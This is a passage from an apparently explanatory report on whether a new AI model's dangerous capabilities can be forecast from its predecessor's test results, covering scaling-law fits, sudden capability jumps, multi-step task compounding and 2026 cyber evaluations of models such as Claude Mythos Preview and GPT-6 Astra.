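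A change in the training recipe can also shift the curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, cite several studies in which models with the same loss tended to perform equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites later work showing that this match between loss and ability holds across changes in scale, design and even tokeniser, but only if the pretraining data stay the same. If part of Model B's efficiency gain came from better data, the developer can't assume that the old curve applies to Model B.

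### The forecast for Model B

Over a short step, the developer can combine the two stages and work directly with compute. The calculation uses log-odds. If a model succeeds with probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, while 10% and 90% have log-odds of about −2.2 and 2.2. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a relation from earlier studies in which log-odds change in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

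log-odds = α + β × log10(C)

The slope β is the gain in log-odds for every tenfold increase in compute.

Model A's upper bound of 4.9% corresponds to log-odds of −2.97. Suppose the slope is 2. Since log10(3) is about 0.48, Model B's log-odds for K = 3 are:

−2.97 + 2 × 0.48 ≈ −2.01

That is a success rate of about 12%, or seven of the 60 tasks. For K = 9 it would be about 26%, or roughly 15 tasks. Both counts are well below 30.

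The developer can also calculate how steep the slope would have to be for Model B to reach 50%. Model B would need to gain 2.97, so this critical slope is 2.97/0.48, or about 6.2, for K = 3. For K = 9 it is about 3.1. For a model family to go from 10% to 90% success, it needs about 160 times as much compute with a slope of 2, about 26 times as much with a slope of 3.1, and only about five times as much with a slope of 6.2.

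The critical slope also depends on Model A's true success rate:

| Model A's true success rate | K = 3 | K = 9 | K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | 6.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.6 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| 0.1% | 14.5 | 7.2 | 4.7 |

If a developer gets a K of 3 but knows a competitor's compute only to within a factor of 10, K could be as high as 30. Even a slope of 2 would then be just enough to take Model B to the threshold.

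The slope of 2 is invented. A real developer has to estimate it for the capability in question, and cannot do so from a family of models that all score zero. Suppose the model before Model A had a third of its effective compute and also failed all 60 tasks. If Model A's true rate is 4.9% and the slope is 2, the earlier model's rate was about 1.9%, and it had a 31% chance of scoring zero. If the slope is 7, the earlier rate was about 0.2%, and the chance of a zero was 90%. The earlier zero therefore fits the steeper slope better, and that slope would put Model B at 59%. The two zeros would also fit a family that is nowhere near the capability, so a developer cannot infer from a run of zeros alone that progress is slow.

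### Forecasts from smaller models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that OpenAI made before it finished training the model. In one, made shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on company code kept out of the training data. It did this by fitting a curve to the losses of models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI described the forecast as highly accurate but did not give a figure for the error.

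The other forecast was of success on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions. It used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and this formula:

average of −ln(success rate) = α × C^(−k)

These extrapolations are hundreds or thousands of times longer than a step of 3, but they don't settle premise 3, because the method would have excluded a dangerous-capability task that no earlier model had solved. OpenAI could only use problems on which the small models had measurable success. It set aside the 15 hardest, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and fitted the formula to problems that every model had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, whose results OpenAI published. It was almost as good for the other groups, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

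OpenAI also gave an example of a capability that was hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had fallen as models got larger, so extrapolating that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed it.

OpenAI's formula gives a different curve from the log-odds line, but their forecasts differ little over a small step. If the true rate was 1.9% for the model before Model A and is 4.9% for Model A, OpenAI's formula predicts 10% for Model B when K = 3, and the log-odds line predicts 12%. When K = 9, they predict 17% and 26%, respectively.

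When a model scores zero on ordinary tests, testers can look for rare successes. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had each model attempt each problem until it passed once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts, and estimated the success rate as passes divided by attempts. They trained two series of models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on a mixture of code and other text, and forecast the largest model's results from those of the smaller ones. Training tokens grew in proportion to parameters, so the largest model used about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest, close to the step in the running example.

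They made each forecast in two ways, by fitting a curve to the average success rate and by fitting one to each problem separately:

| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast from separate problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
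| Emoji Movie, mixed series | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The best of these eight forecasts had a relative error of 0.05%, the figure Hu and colleagues report in their abstract, and the worst had relative errors of about 20%. All eight were off by less than one percentage point, which is good evidence that a trend can be measurable at success rates far below what 60 single attempts would detect. But no success rate in the table is above 6%, so none of these forecasts covered the steep part of the S-curve, where a model would cross a 50% threshold.

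On five of eight further tasks, improvement accelerated with model size, which Hu and colleagues' formula does not allow. A forecast from the smaller models would therefore have been too low. On the other three, one or both of the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues fitted curves to the five accelerating tasks afterwards and did not claim to have predicted the results.

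Making 100,000 attempts per task is affordable when a model only has to write a short function, but at about $10 an attempt, as in AISI's long cyber tasks, it would cost $1 million per task.

A method that needs less compute is to make the tasks easier. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives models varying amounts of helpful information they would not normally have, so that even small models score above zero. The target was a model trained with 10^23 FLOP, which scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Hinted results from models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP were enough to forecast this score to within three percentage points. A standard forecast from the same models was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the target's compute.

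This result is worrying for the predecessor argument because the standard forecast underestimated the model's ability by about half, which is an error in the unsafe direction. But an error of this size would not overturn the conclusion about Model B. A forecast of about 14% instead of 26% is off by roughly 0.8 in log-odds. Adding that to Model B's forecast would raise it from 12% to 22%, still below the threshold.

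For hacking tasks, testers might tell the models which file contains the flaw, or what kind of flaw to look for, and measure how quickly success rises with compute at each level of help. The developer would have to argue that success rises at a similar rate without the hints, which could be false if finding the right file is the hardest part of the task.

### Forecasts from general ability

A developer with too few models of its own can use other companies' models to estimate the trend. Ruan and colleagues collected standard benchmark results for 77 models from 21 families and found that a single general factor explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three factors explained about 97%. They proposed that families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into these general abilities, but that general abilities relate to success on a particular task in the same way for every family. They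 could then express any model's ability as the compute that Meta's Llama 2 family would need to match it, a form of effective compute estimated from benchmark results.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" fitted curves to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute used for the smallest Llama 2 model, and tested the forecasts on 30 stronger models. The formulas were published in May 2024 and checked that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. On four tasks that other researchers had called emergent because the ability seemed to appear suddenly with scale, success followed a smooth S-curve, and results from weak models were often enough to forecast where it would rise. Forecasts from training compute alone were much worse, probably because the same amount of compute produces different abilities in different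 model families.

Ruan and colleagues also forecast how well models would perform as agents, which take many actions in a row. They held out the top tenth of models on each of two agent benchmarks and reported accurate predictions for them. This is encouraging because many dangerous-capability tests use agents, but the held-out models were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 on the other.

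This method requires the successor's scores on ordinary benchmarks, so a developer can use it only after training the model. It can help the developer decide whether to run a full evaluation, but not whether to start training.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods that need only a model's training compute or release date. Some go straight to a benchmark score, while others first predict a measure of general ability. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date, fitted each method to the older ones and forecast the best of the newer ones on six benchmarks. The typical error was:

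| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Chatbot Arena rating, from users' preferences | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Main factor in benchmark scores | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

On the 60 tasks, these errors would amount to five to 12 tasks. An error of that size would not change the conclusion drawn from a forecast of seven tasks for Model B, but it might if the forecast were 20. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because few models are at the frontier at any one time and some of the test periods were only two months long.

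Pimpale and colleagues then used the release date and the Chatbot Arena rating to forecast scores for January 2026. They predicted 54% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best elicitation. For the hacking exercises in Cybench, the corresponding predictions were 55% and 66%. The 33-point gap on SWE-bench Verified is larger than the typical error of any of the six methods, so assuming the wrong level of elicitation can make a forecast less accurate than choosing the wrong curve.

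The forecast for SWE-bench Verified also assumed that a perfect model would score 100%. OpenAI's audit implies that at least 16% of the tasks are faulty, so a model could score below 87% without lacking any ability. If the developer overestimates the maximum achievable score, it will also get the slope wrong.

Newer methods can reduce the average error further. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to predict how accuracy tends to develop, using the training histories of open models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for ordinary S-shaped curves. Even an error of 3.6 points is equivalent to only about two of the 60 tasks. But the error on a few tasks can be large even when the average is small, and a safety argument usually concerns one capability.

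### Tasks that do not follow the trend

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, performance fell with scale, rose and fell, fluctuated too much to show a clear trend, showed no trend, or rose suddenly after a long flat stretch.

Some of these failures are not dangerous. If a model gets worse with scale, a developer that expected improvement will overestimate its successor, which is a safe error. Sudden breakthroughs are the main threat to an inability claim. The 39% comes from ordinary benchmarks, such as reading comprehension and common-sense questions, so it is not a general rate for dangerous capabilities. But it is low enough that a developer should have to show that its own tasks follow a trend rather than assume it.

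When a developer forecasts Model B's task success from its loss, seemingly minor choices can change the forecast, such as which text the developer uses to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a test called CoQA. Among models with the same loss on C4, those trained on RedPajama did better on the test. When the researchers measured loss on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 did better.

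The same task can also scale differently in two studies. Performance on CommonsenseQA improved smoothly in one study but rose and fell in another, which used fewer answer choices and differed in other details. Performance on BoolQ seemed to show no trend in one study, but only because the models tested covered too narrow a range of losses. The developer of Model B could miss a trend for the same reason if it fits its curve to a few models of similar size.

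Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is also hard to predict because it depends on how a model distributes probability over the wrong answers as well as how much it gives the right one, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-choice question a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong answer gets 0.2 and the model chooses correctly, but if it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong answer, it chooses incorrectly.

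Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect on five model families and 12 benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the score and training compute. When the score was the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, about 90% of questions on a science test had a correlation above 0.75. When they considered only the listed choices and rescaled the probabilities to add up to one, the share fell to about 40%. It fell further when they marked each answer as right or wrong. The errors don't cancel out over many questions, so a longer test would not solve the problem.

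This matters for biology, where many tests are multiple-choice, and less for the 60 tasks if they have no listed answers. Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest fitting the trend to the probability of the correct answer and converting it to accuracy only at the end. That doesn't work well for open-ended tasks, because a model can write a working program or attack in many ways, and a low probability for one of them is little evidence about the rest.

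Combining tasks makes trends smoother but can hide the trend for the capability in question. *AI Cartography* (2026) separates a general factor in benchmark scores from abilities specific to individual benchmarks. The general factor rises strongly with model size, while some of the specific abilities hardly change. If the 60 tasks include hacking, chemistry and persuasion, the developer should fit a separate trend for each of these areas.

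*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) calls forecasts of task performance noisier and less reliable than forecasts of loss, but cites work in which accuracy often followed simple power laws in compute when researchers controlled the training conditions. This fits the other studies, in which forecasts work best within one carefully controlled family, on tasks where the smaller models already have some success. A developer's own models may form such a family, but they are a weaker basis for forecasting performance on tasks where they all score zero.

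### Estimating the slope for a dangerous capability

None of these studies forecast a developer's dangerous-capability score for a new model and then compared the forecast with the result after release. The forecasts for Cybench come closest, because hacking exercises are a common proxy for dangerous cyber ability. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a more direct method, in which researchers would measure how much several older models help people with a harmful task and fit a formula that predicts this help from public benchmark scores. For a minor new version, the developer would run the benchmarks, and would run trials with people only as spot checks or when the forecast exceeds a threshold.

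The proposal addresses a real problem, because trials with people can take months. But each trial of an older model gives the formula only one data point, and a formula that uses several benchmarks has several coefficients to estimate. The spot checks are therefore essential, especially for models that the formula rates as safe.

In the running example, the developer could write 60 easier versions of its tasks. Suppose Model A solves six of them and the previous model, which had a third of the effective compute, solves three. The estimated slope is about 1.6, and if the two results are independent, the 95% interval runs from roughly −1.4 to 4.6. If the slope is the same on the harder tasks, the whole interval is below 6.2, the critical slope for K = 3. But its upper end is well above 3.1, the critical slope for K = 9, so the developer could not rule out that Model B would reach the threshold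 if K were 9.

Testing models that differ more in compute would narrow the interval. With a hundredfold gap instead of a threefold one, the interval would be about a quarter as wide for the same uncertainty in the scores. But the smaller model would probably need hints or even easier tasks to score above zero.

The developer should also test its method by forecasting Model A's scores from those of earlier models. This test is useful only if the scores vary. If every model in the family has scored zero, a method that always predicts zero would pass this test but fail on the first model to gain the capability.

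*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates the best performance attainable at a given level of compute, rather than the average. This estimate is more useful for claiming that a model lacks a capability, because that claim has to hold even with the best elicitation.

During training, the developer can update its forecast with results from checkpoints. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a system that predicts when an ability will appear within a training run. In a blind test on ten new runs, the ability appeared within the forecast interval every time, and the system raised no false alarms in 18 runs designed so that the ability could not develop. By the same calculation that gave Model A's upper bound, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. For a dangerous capability, a developer would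 want a much longer record before replacing a test with such a forecast.

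## Sharp jumps in performance

With a slope of 2 and K = 3, Model B should solve about seven of the 60 tasks. It would solve 30 if its success rose about three times as steeply. A sharp jump is a rise like this, much larger than the scaling trend predicted. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether language models really make such jumps or whether the tests create them.

### Abilities that smaller models lack

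*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near random guessing up to some scale, then rises well above it. The paper collects dozens of examples. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, until a version trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP did much better. Google's LaMDA models did not improve similarly until about 10^23 FLOP, so the same ability can appear at different scales in different model families.

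"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes an example that is close to a failed inference from an earlier model to a later one. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that its design or training objective might be the reason. Google then trained PaLM without the major design changes they had proposed. PaLM's performance rose to well above chance between the version trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and the one trained with about eight times as much compute, 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

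These examples are weaker evidence about jumps within a threefold increase in training compute, because several of them depend on the two largest GPT-3 models, which differ about thirteenfold. Gradual improvement between two models that far apart would look like a jump.

Wei and colleagues also found that some elicitation methods only work above a certain scale. Asking a model to write out its reasoning worked better than ordinary prompting only once training compute reached about 10^23 FLOP. Fine-tuning on instructions hurt the performance of models trained with 7 × 10^21 FLOP or less but improved that of models trained with 10^23. Other researchers soon got the method to work on smaller models of a different design. Careful elicitation that added little to Model A's score might therefore add much more to Model B's, which is a problem if the developer tests Model B only lightly because of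 Model A's result.

### The reply that scoring creates the jumps

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that apparent emergence comes from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a model must write a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is correct. If its chance of getting each digit right rises from 40% to 60% to 80% over three model sizes, its score rises from 1% to 8% to 33%. Counting correct digits instead would show steady progress. Quanta Magazine describes a similar result for addition, where larger models got progressively more digits right.

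Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They measured loss on six emergent tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were flat, but they could not use this to predict the scale at which scores would rise. They also noted that jumps occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. But marking a multiple-choice answer right or wrong also hides gradual changes in the probability the model gives the correct answer, which weakens this objection.

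The reply should reassure a developer that can measure partial progress and only needs to know whether its models are improving steadily. It is much less reassuring if the capability threshold is all-or-nothing. An attacker whose model completes 19 of 20 necessary steps has not broken in, whichever metric the developer uses. If successful attacks suddenly become common, the danger has risen sharply, even if every underlying skill improved smoothly.

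The threshold in the running example is of this kind, because it counts complete solutions. The developer can still use finer measures, but it has to convert the results back into a count of complete solutions, which magnifies small errors.

### From single steps to complete solutions

Suppose each of the 60 tasks has 20 steps, all of which must succeed. If the model succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it solves the whole task with probability p^20:

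| Success at each step | Success at all 20 steps | Expected solutions out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 0.7 |
| 86% | 4.9% | 3 |
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 94% | 29% | 17 |
| 97% | 54% | 33 |
| 99% | 82% | 49 |

A model that succeeds at 80% of steps has about an even chance of solving none of the 60 tasks. A model that succeeds at 97% of steps has the capability. Its success rate per step is only about a fifth higher, but it is 47 times as likely to solve a whole task.

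The developer can calculate a critical slope for single steps, as it did for whole tasks. Model A's upper bound of 4.9% corresponds to 86% success per step, or log-odds of 1.82. To solve half of the tasks, Model B would need 96.6% per step, or log-odds of 3.35. For K = 3, the critical slope is therefore:

(3.35 − 1.82) / 0.48 ≈ 3.2

For K = 9, it is about 1.6.

This slope of 3.2 and the critical slope of 6.2 from the last section describe the same rise, from 4.9% to 50% of tasks, but in different units. The first measures success at single steps and the second measures success at whole tasks. The smaller number therefore does not mean that the jump is more likely, and a developer must not put a slope measured on steps into the formula for whole tasks. With a slope of 2 per step, starting from 86%, Model B would reach 94% per step for K = 3 and solve about 18 tasks. For K = 9 it would solve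 about 37 and cross the threshold. A slope of 2 for whole tasks gave only 7 tasks for K = 3 and 15 for K = 9.

Working with steps lets evaluators use data from failed attempts. If attempts end at the first failed step, a model with 80% success per step completes about four steps on average. With a slope of 2 per step, a model with a third of its effective compute would complete only about one and a half. Both would probably score zero or close to it on the 60 tasks, but the number of steps they completed would show clear progress.

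Those records would also narrow the estimate for the stronger model. Sixty attempts would include about 300 individual steps, enough to estimate that model's success rate per step at between roughly 75% and 85%. With a slope of 2 and K = 3, its successor would then solve between five and 16 tasks. The developer could use this forecast, but an uncertainty of five percentage points either way in the success rate per step would produce a threefold range in the number of tasks solved.

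Real steps differ in difficulty. A model that succeeds 99% of the time at each of 19 steps and 1.4% of the time at the last one also solves 1.2% of tasks. It nearly always gets stuck in the same place, so the average number of completed steps would hardly change until it learned that one step. A failed step also doesn't always end the attempt. If a model with 80% success per step learned to notice each failure and try once more, and the second try were independent, its success per step would rise to 96%. It would then solve 44% of the tasks instead of 1.2%, even though its first tries were no better. The counter-case for Model B described this kind of change.

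OpenAI applies similar reasoning to biology in its GPT-5.6 system card. When explaining how it set a threshold for a test of protein-binding prediction, it notes that errors compound across the steps of an experiment, so one unreliable step can hold back a whole project. It expects capability to change qualitatively once the success rate at each step passes a relatively high level.

### Jumps that finer measures do not remove

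Better metrics do not smooth out every jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites Schaeffer's finding that 8% of the tasks with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, remained emergent. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, likewise finds that continuous metrics smooth only some jumps.

One explanation for sharp jumps is that a model needs a minimum size or quality to learn certain things. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a Transformer can solve only with a minimum number of layers, and harder versions of the task require more layers. A model with too few layers cannot solve the task, whichever metric is used to score it. This is a strong counterexample to the claim that sharp jumps always result from the choice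 of metric, but it concerns one simple task, and nobody knows which dangerous capabilities have a similar limit.

Du and colleagues proposed in 2024 that an ability appears only after pretraining loss falls below a certain threshold. In the running example, Model A's loss is 2.10 and Model B's is 2.08. If the threshold for the dangerous capability were 2.09, a curve fitted to Model A and its predecessors would not reveal it. A developer could locate the threshold only with models on both sides of it, and no such set of models exists for a capability that no model has yet shown.

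A different explanation, from Zhao and colleagues, is that a model may gain or miss an ability partly by luck. They trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each model size, they trained 200 models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters. Some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, and the rest had not.

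As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model at each size could see either a jump or a smooth line, depending on the random seeds. The runs still formed two clusters when Zhao and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure based on loss.

The same training recipe can produce language models with and without an ability. In one experiment, researchers reset the last attention layer and the output layer of two small Qwen2.5 models, then trained each one further in 80 separate runs on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When 10% of the data came from MMLU, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into one group that scored near 0% and another that scored at least 25%, the score from guessing. The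 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around 25% or more. The higher-scoring runs of the smaller model had mainly learned to answer in the right format, which is a much simpler ability than hacking, and resetting two parts of a model is only a substitute for training it again from scratch.

Loss on general text did not cluster this way, so two runs could look the same in effective compute even though only one had learned the ability.

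For the developer of Model B, this means that premise 1 may be true of Model A only by chance. The 60 tasks provide a sample of what Model A can do, but Model A is a single sample of what its recipe can produce. Suppose three earlier models all lacked the capability, and each training run had the same chance of producing it. By the calculation that gave Model A's upper bound, that chance could be as high as 63%:

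1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

Adding more tasks would not lower this figure, because the uncertainty comes from differences between training runs. The figure is probably too pessimistic for a capability that draws on many separate skills, since good and bad luck would partly cancel out. But a short series of failures can establish little if luck matters much.

Training several copies of a frontier model would be far too expensive, but a developer could train many small models with different random seeds and look for rare successes. In the addition experiment, some runs succeeded at sizes much smaller than most runs needed, so a few successes among small models would be an early warning.

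Zhao and colleagues cite a finding by Snell and colleagues (2024) that fine-tuning on an emergent task can make the ability appear at a smaller scale. This suggests that some smaller models have the capacity for a task but have seen too few examples of it. If Model A began to solve the 60 tasks after training on similar ones, its size would not have been the obstacle, and Model B might learn the ability from its ordinary training data. If heavy fine-tuning made no difference to Model A, the developer would have somewhat more reason to think the capability was far off.

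### The cyber results of spring 2026

The clearest recent case is The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished the attack, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished in three of ten attempts. A month later, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished in three of ten. Earlier models from both companies had never finished.

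The difference was much smaller on separate, shorter exercises. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of the tasks at one of AISI's easier levels, broadly comparable to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The multi-step calculation predicts this pattern, because a small advantage at each step becomes a large one over a long sequence.

If every step were equally hard and attempts ended at the first failure, Opus 4.6's average of 16 completed steps would imply about 95.4% success per step, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 would imply about 97.6%. At those rates, Opus 4.6 would finish roughly 22% of attempts and Mythos Preview roughly 46%. They actually finished 0% and 30%, which suggests that attempts tend to get stuck at a few hard steps.

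The samples are also small. AISI gave each model ten attempts at the full token budget. If the models were equally good, all three completions would come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The completions alone are therefore weak evidence of a sharp jump between the two models, and the average number of steps is more informative.

The simulations are easier than real attacks in some respects. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, and it is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

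AISI had also fitted a trend to a separate set of shorter cyber tasks. It measured each task's length by how long a human expert would need, and estimated the longest tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends.

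AISI had checked that the February estimate did not depend on any single model. Leaving out any one model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The trend still underestimated the next two models. A developer whose own trend passes this test should not take that as evidence that the next model will follow the trend.

AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the beginning of a faster trend. It also could not measure well how far above the trend they were, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Test scores can't show the size of a jump when models score close to 100%, or that a jump is approaching when they all score zero.

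### How OpenAI's assessment of Astra changed

OpenAI's assessments changed just as quickly that summer. In four consecutive assessments, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity but below Critical. The last appeared in the GPT-5.6 system card on 9 July 2026.

OpenAI tested Sol directly instead of simply assuming it was below Critical because its predecessors had been. It gave Sol a large compute budget to look for flaws in widely used, well-protected software. Sol produced no working critical-severity exploit for any of the programs in their standard configurations. OpenAI then applied this result to two other models, Terra and Luna, because they were smaller and did worse on proxy tests such as capture-the-flag exercises. This was still an argument from one model to others, but arguing from a larger model to smaller ones is safer than the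 reverse.

In the same tests, Sol made partial progress. It kept up research for several days at a time, found credible flaws and developed parts of exploits, including one that GPT-5.5 had failed to develop as far. OpenAI thought the main obstacle was judgement about which leads to pursue and how to develop them. In AISI's tests on a second simulated network, Doing Life, Sol similarly never finished but reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts.

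Outside testers differed on how much Sol had improved on GPT-5.5. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found Sol on a par with GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. In Irregular's long attack scenarios, Sol succeeded 28% of the time, only about three percentage points more than GPT-5.5. AISI found a larger gain on The Last Ones, which Sol finished in seven of ten attempts, compared with two for GPT-5.5. (In May, AISI had reported three of ten for GPT-5.5.) Someone who had seen only Irregular's results could reasonably have expected the next model to bring a small gain too.

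On 7 August, 29 days after the system card, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal tests over the previous few days and expert assessments. OpenAI did not claim that Astra had reached Critical, but it could no longer make the inability claim it had made for Sol, and its policy required it to act on that. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

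On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called the evidence preliminary and said that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet it. In expert-led assessments, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

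The four earlier judgements could not have ruled this out. Even if every new flagship had the same chance of reaching Critical, four failures in a row would be compatible with a chance of up to 53%. Sol's partial progress in its tests was better evidence of what might come next than its failure to finish them.

Irregular's results suggest how uneven the step was. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two models on the same version of FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 and Sol 34. On long scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Tests of single skills changed less:

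| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Long scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

This again fits the multi-step effect, although the gains were smaller partly because Sol was already close to the maximum on two of the single-skill tests.

The choice of tasks also affects whether a jump crosses a threshold. Success on all of FrontierCyber rose from 15% to 38%, equivalent to going from nine to 23 of the 60 tasks in the running example, which is a large increase but still below the threshold of 30. On the challenges Irregular had rated easy, it rose from 14% to 63%, equivalent to going from eight to 38 tasks. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The evidence for Critical therefore comes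 mainly from OpenAI's own expert-led tests.

### Steady general progress and jumps in one field

General measures of capability showed no comparable break. AISI estimated that the doubling time in METR's tests of software tasks, a broader field than hacking, was 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. One model has a limited effect on a fitted trend, so this does not prove that Mythos Preview was close to METR's trend. In cybersecurity, by contrast, AISI found that the same model was well above the trend. Similarly, Astra scored only four points higher than Sol on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but succeeded more than twice as often on Irregular's long scenarios.

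A general index can miss a jump like this even if the jump comes from ordinary general progress. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks that cyber abilities increasingly arise as a by-product of gains in areas such as autonomy and programming. If so, small gains in reliability would become large gains on long tasks. The index would still contain the information a forecaster needs, but the forecaster would be wrong to assume that cyber success rises in proportion to it.

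Alternatively, the developer may have improved something that matters much more for hacking than for most benchmarks, for instance through reinforcement learning on long programming tasks. The index would then not reflect this improvement, so no curve fitted to the index would have predicted the jump.

A developer can use its own results to judge which explanation is more likely. The first is more likely if success at single steps rose about as much as expected from the general score and only complete solutions jumped. The second is more likely if success at single steps also rose much faster than the general score. OpenAI and Irregular have not published results for Astra in enough detail for outsiders to make this comparison.

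In either case, a modest change in a general score is weak evidence that Model B is still below the threshold. In Irregular's long scenarios, the rise from 27% to 59% is a gain of about 1.4 in log-odds over four points on the index. If the 60 tasks behaved in the same way, a model at Model A's upper bound of 4.9% would need to gain about nine points to reach 50%. That estimate comes from two models and a different set of tasks, so the true figure could easily be half or twice as large. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored eight points above OpenAI's Astra about two months later, so leading models released only months apart can differ by nearly nine points.

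## Changes in training methods and in how models are run

A scaling trend describes what happens when a developer makes a model larger and keeps the rest of its recipe the same. Premise 4 assumes that Model B was made this way, with no change relevant to the capability beyond what the compute step measures, but this is rarely true of real successors.

A scaling trend can hold for the next model trained in the old way but fail for models trained in new ways, as the case of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shows. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used eight Llama 3 models (1 billion to 405 billion parameters, all released within eight months) to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5, which had about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, did at least as well as this trend predicted. Meanwhile, other developers were getting better results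 from smaller models by changing other parts of training. According to Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

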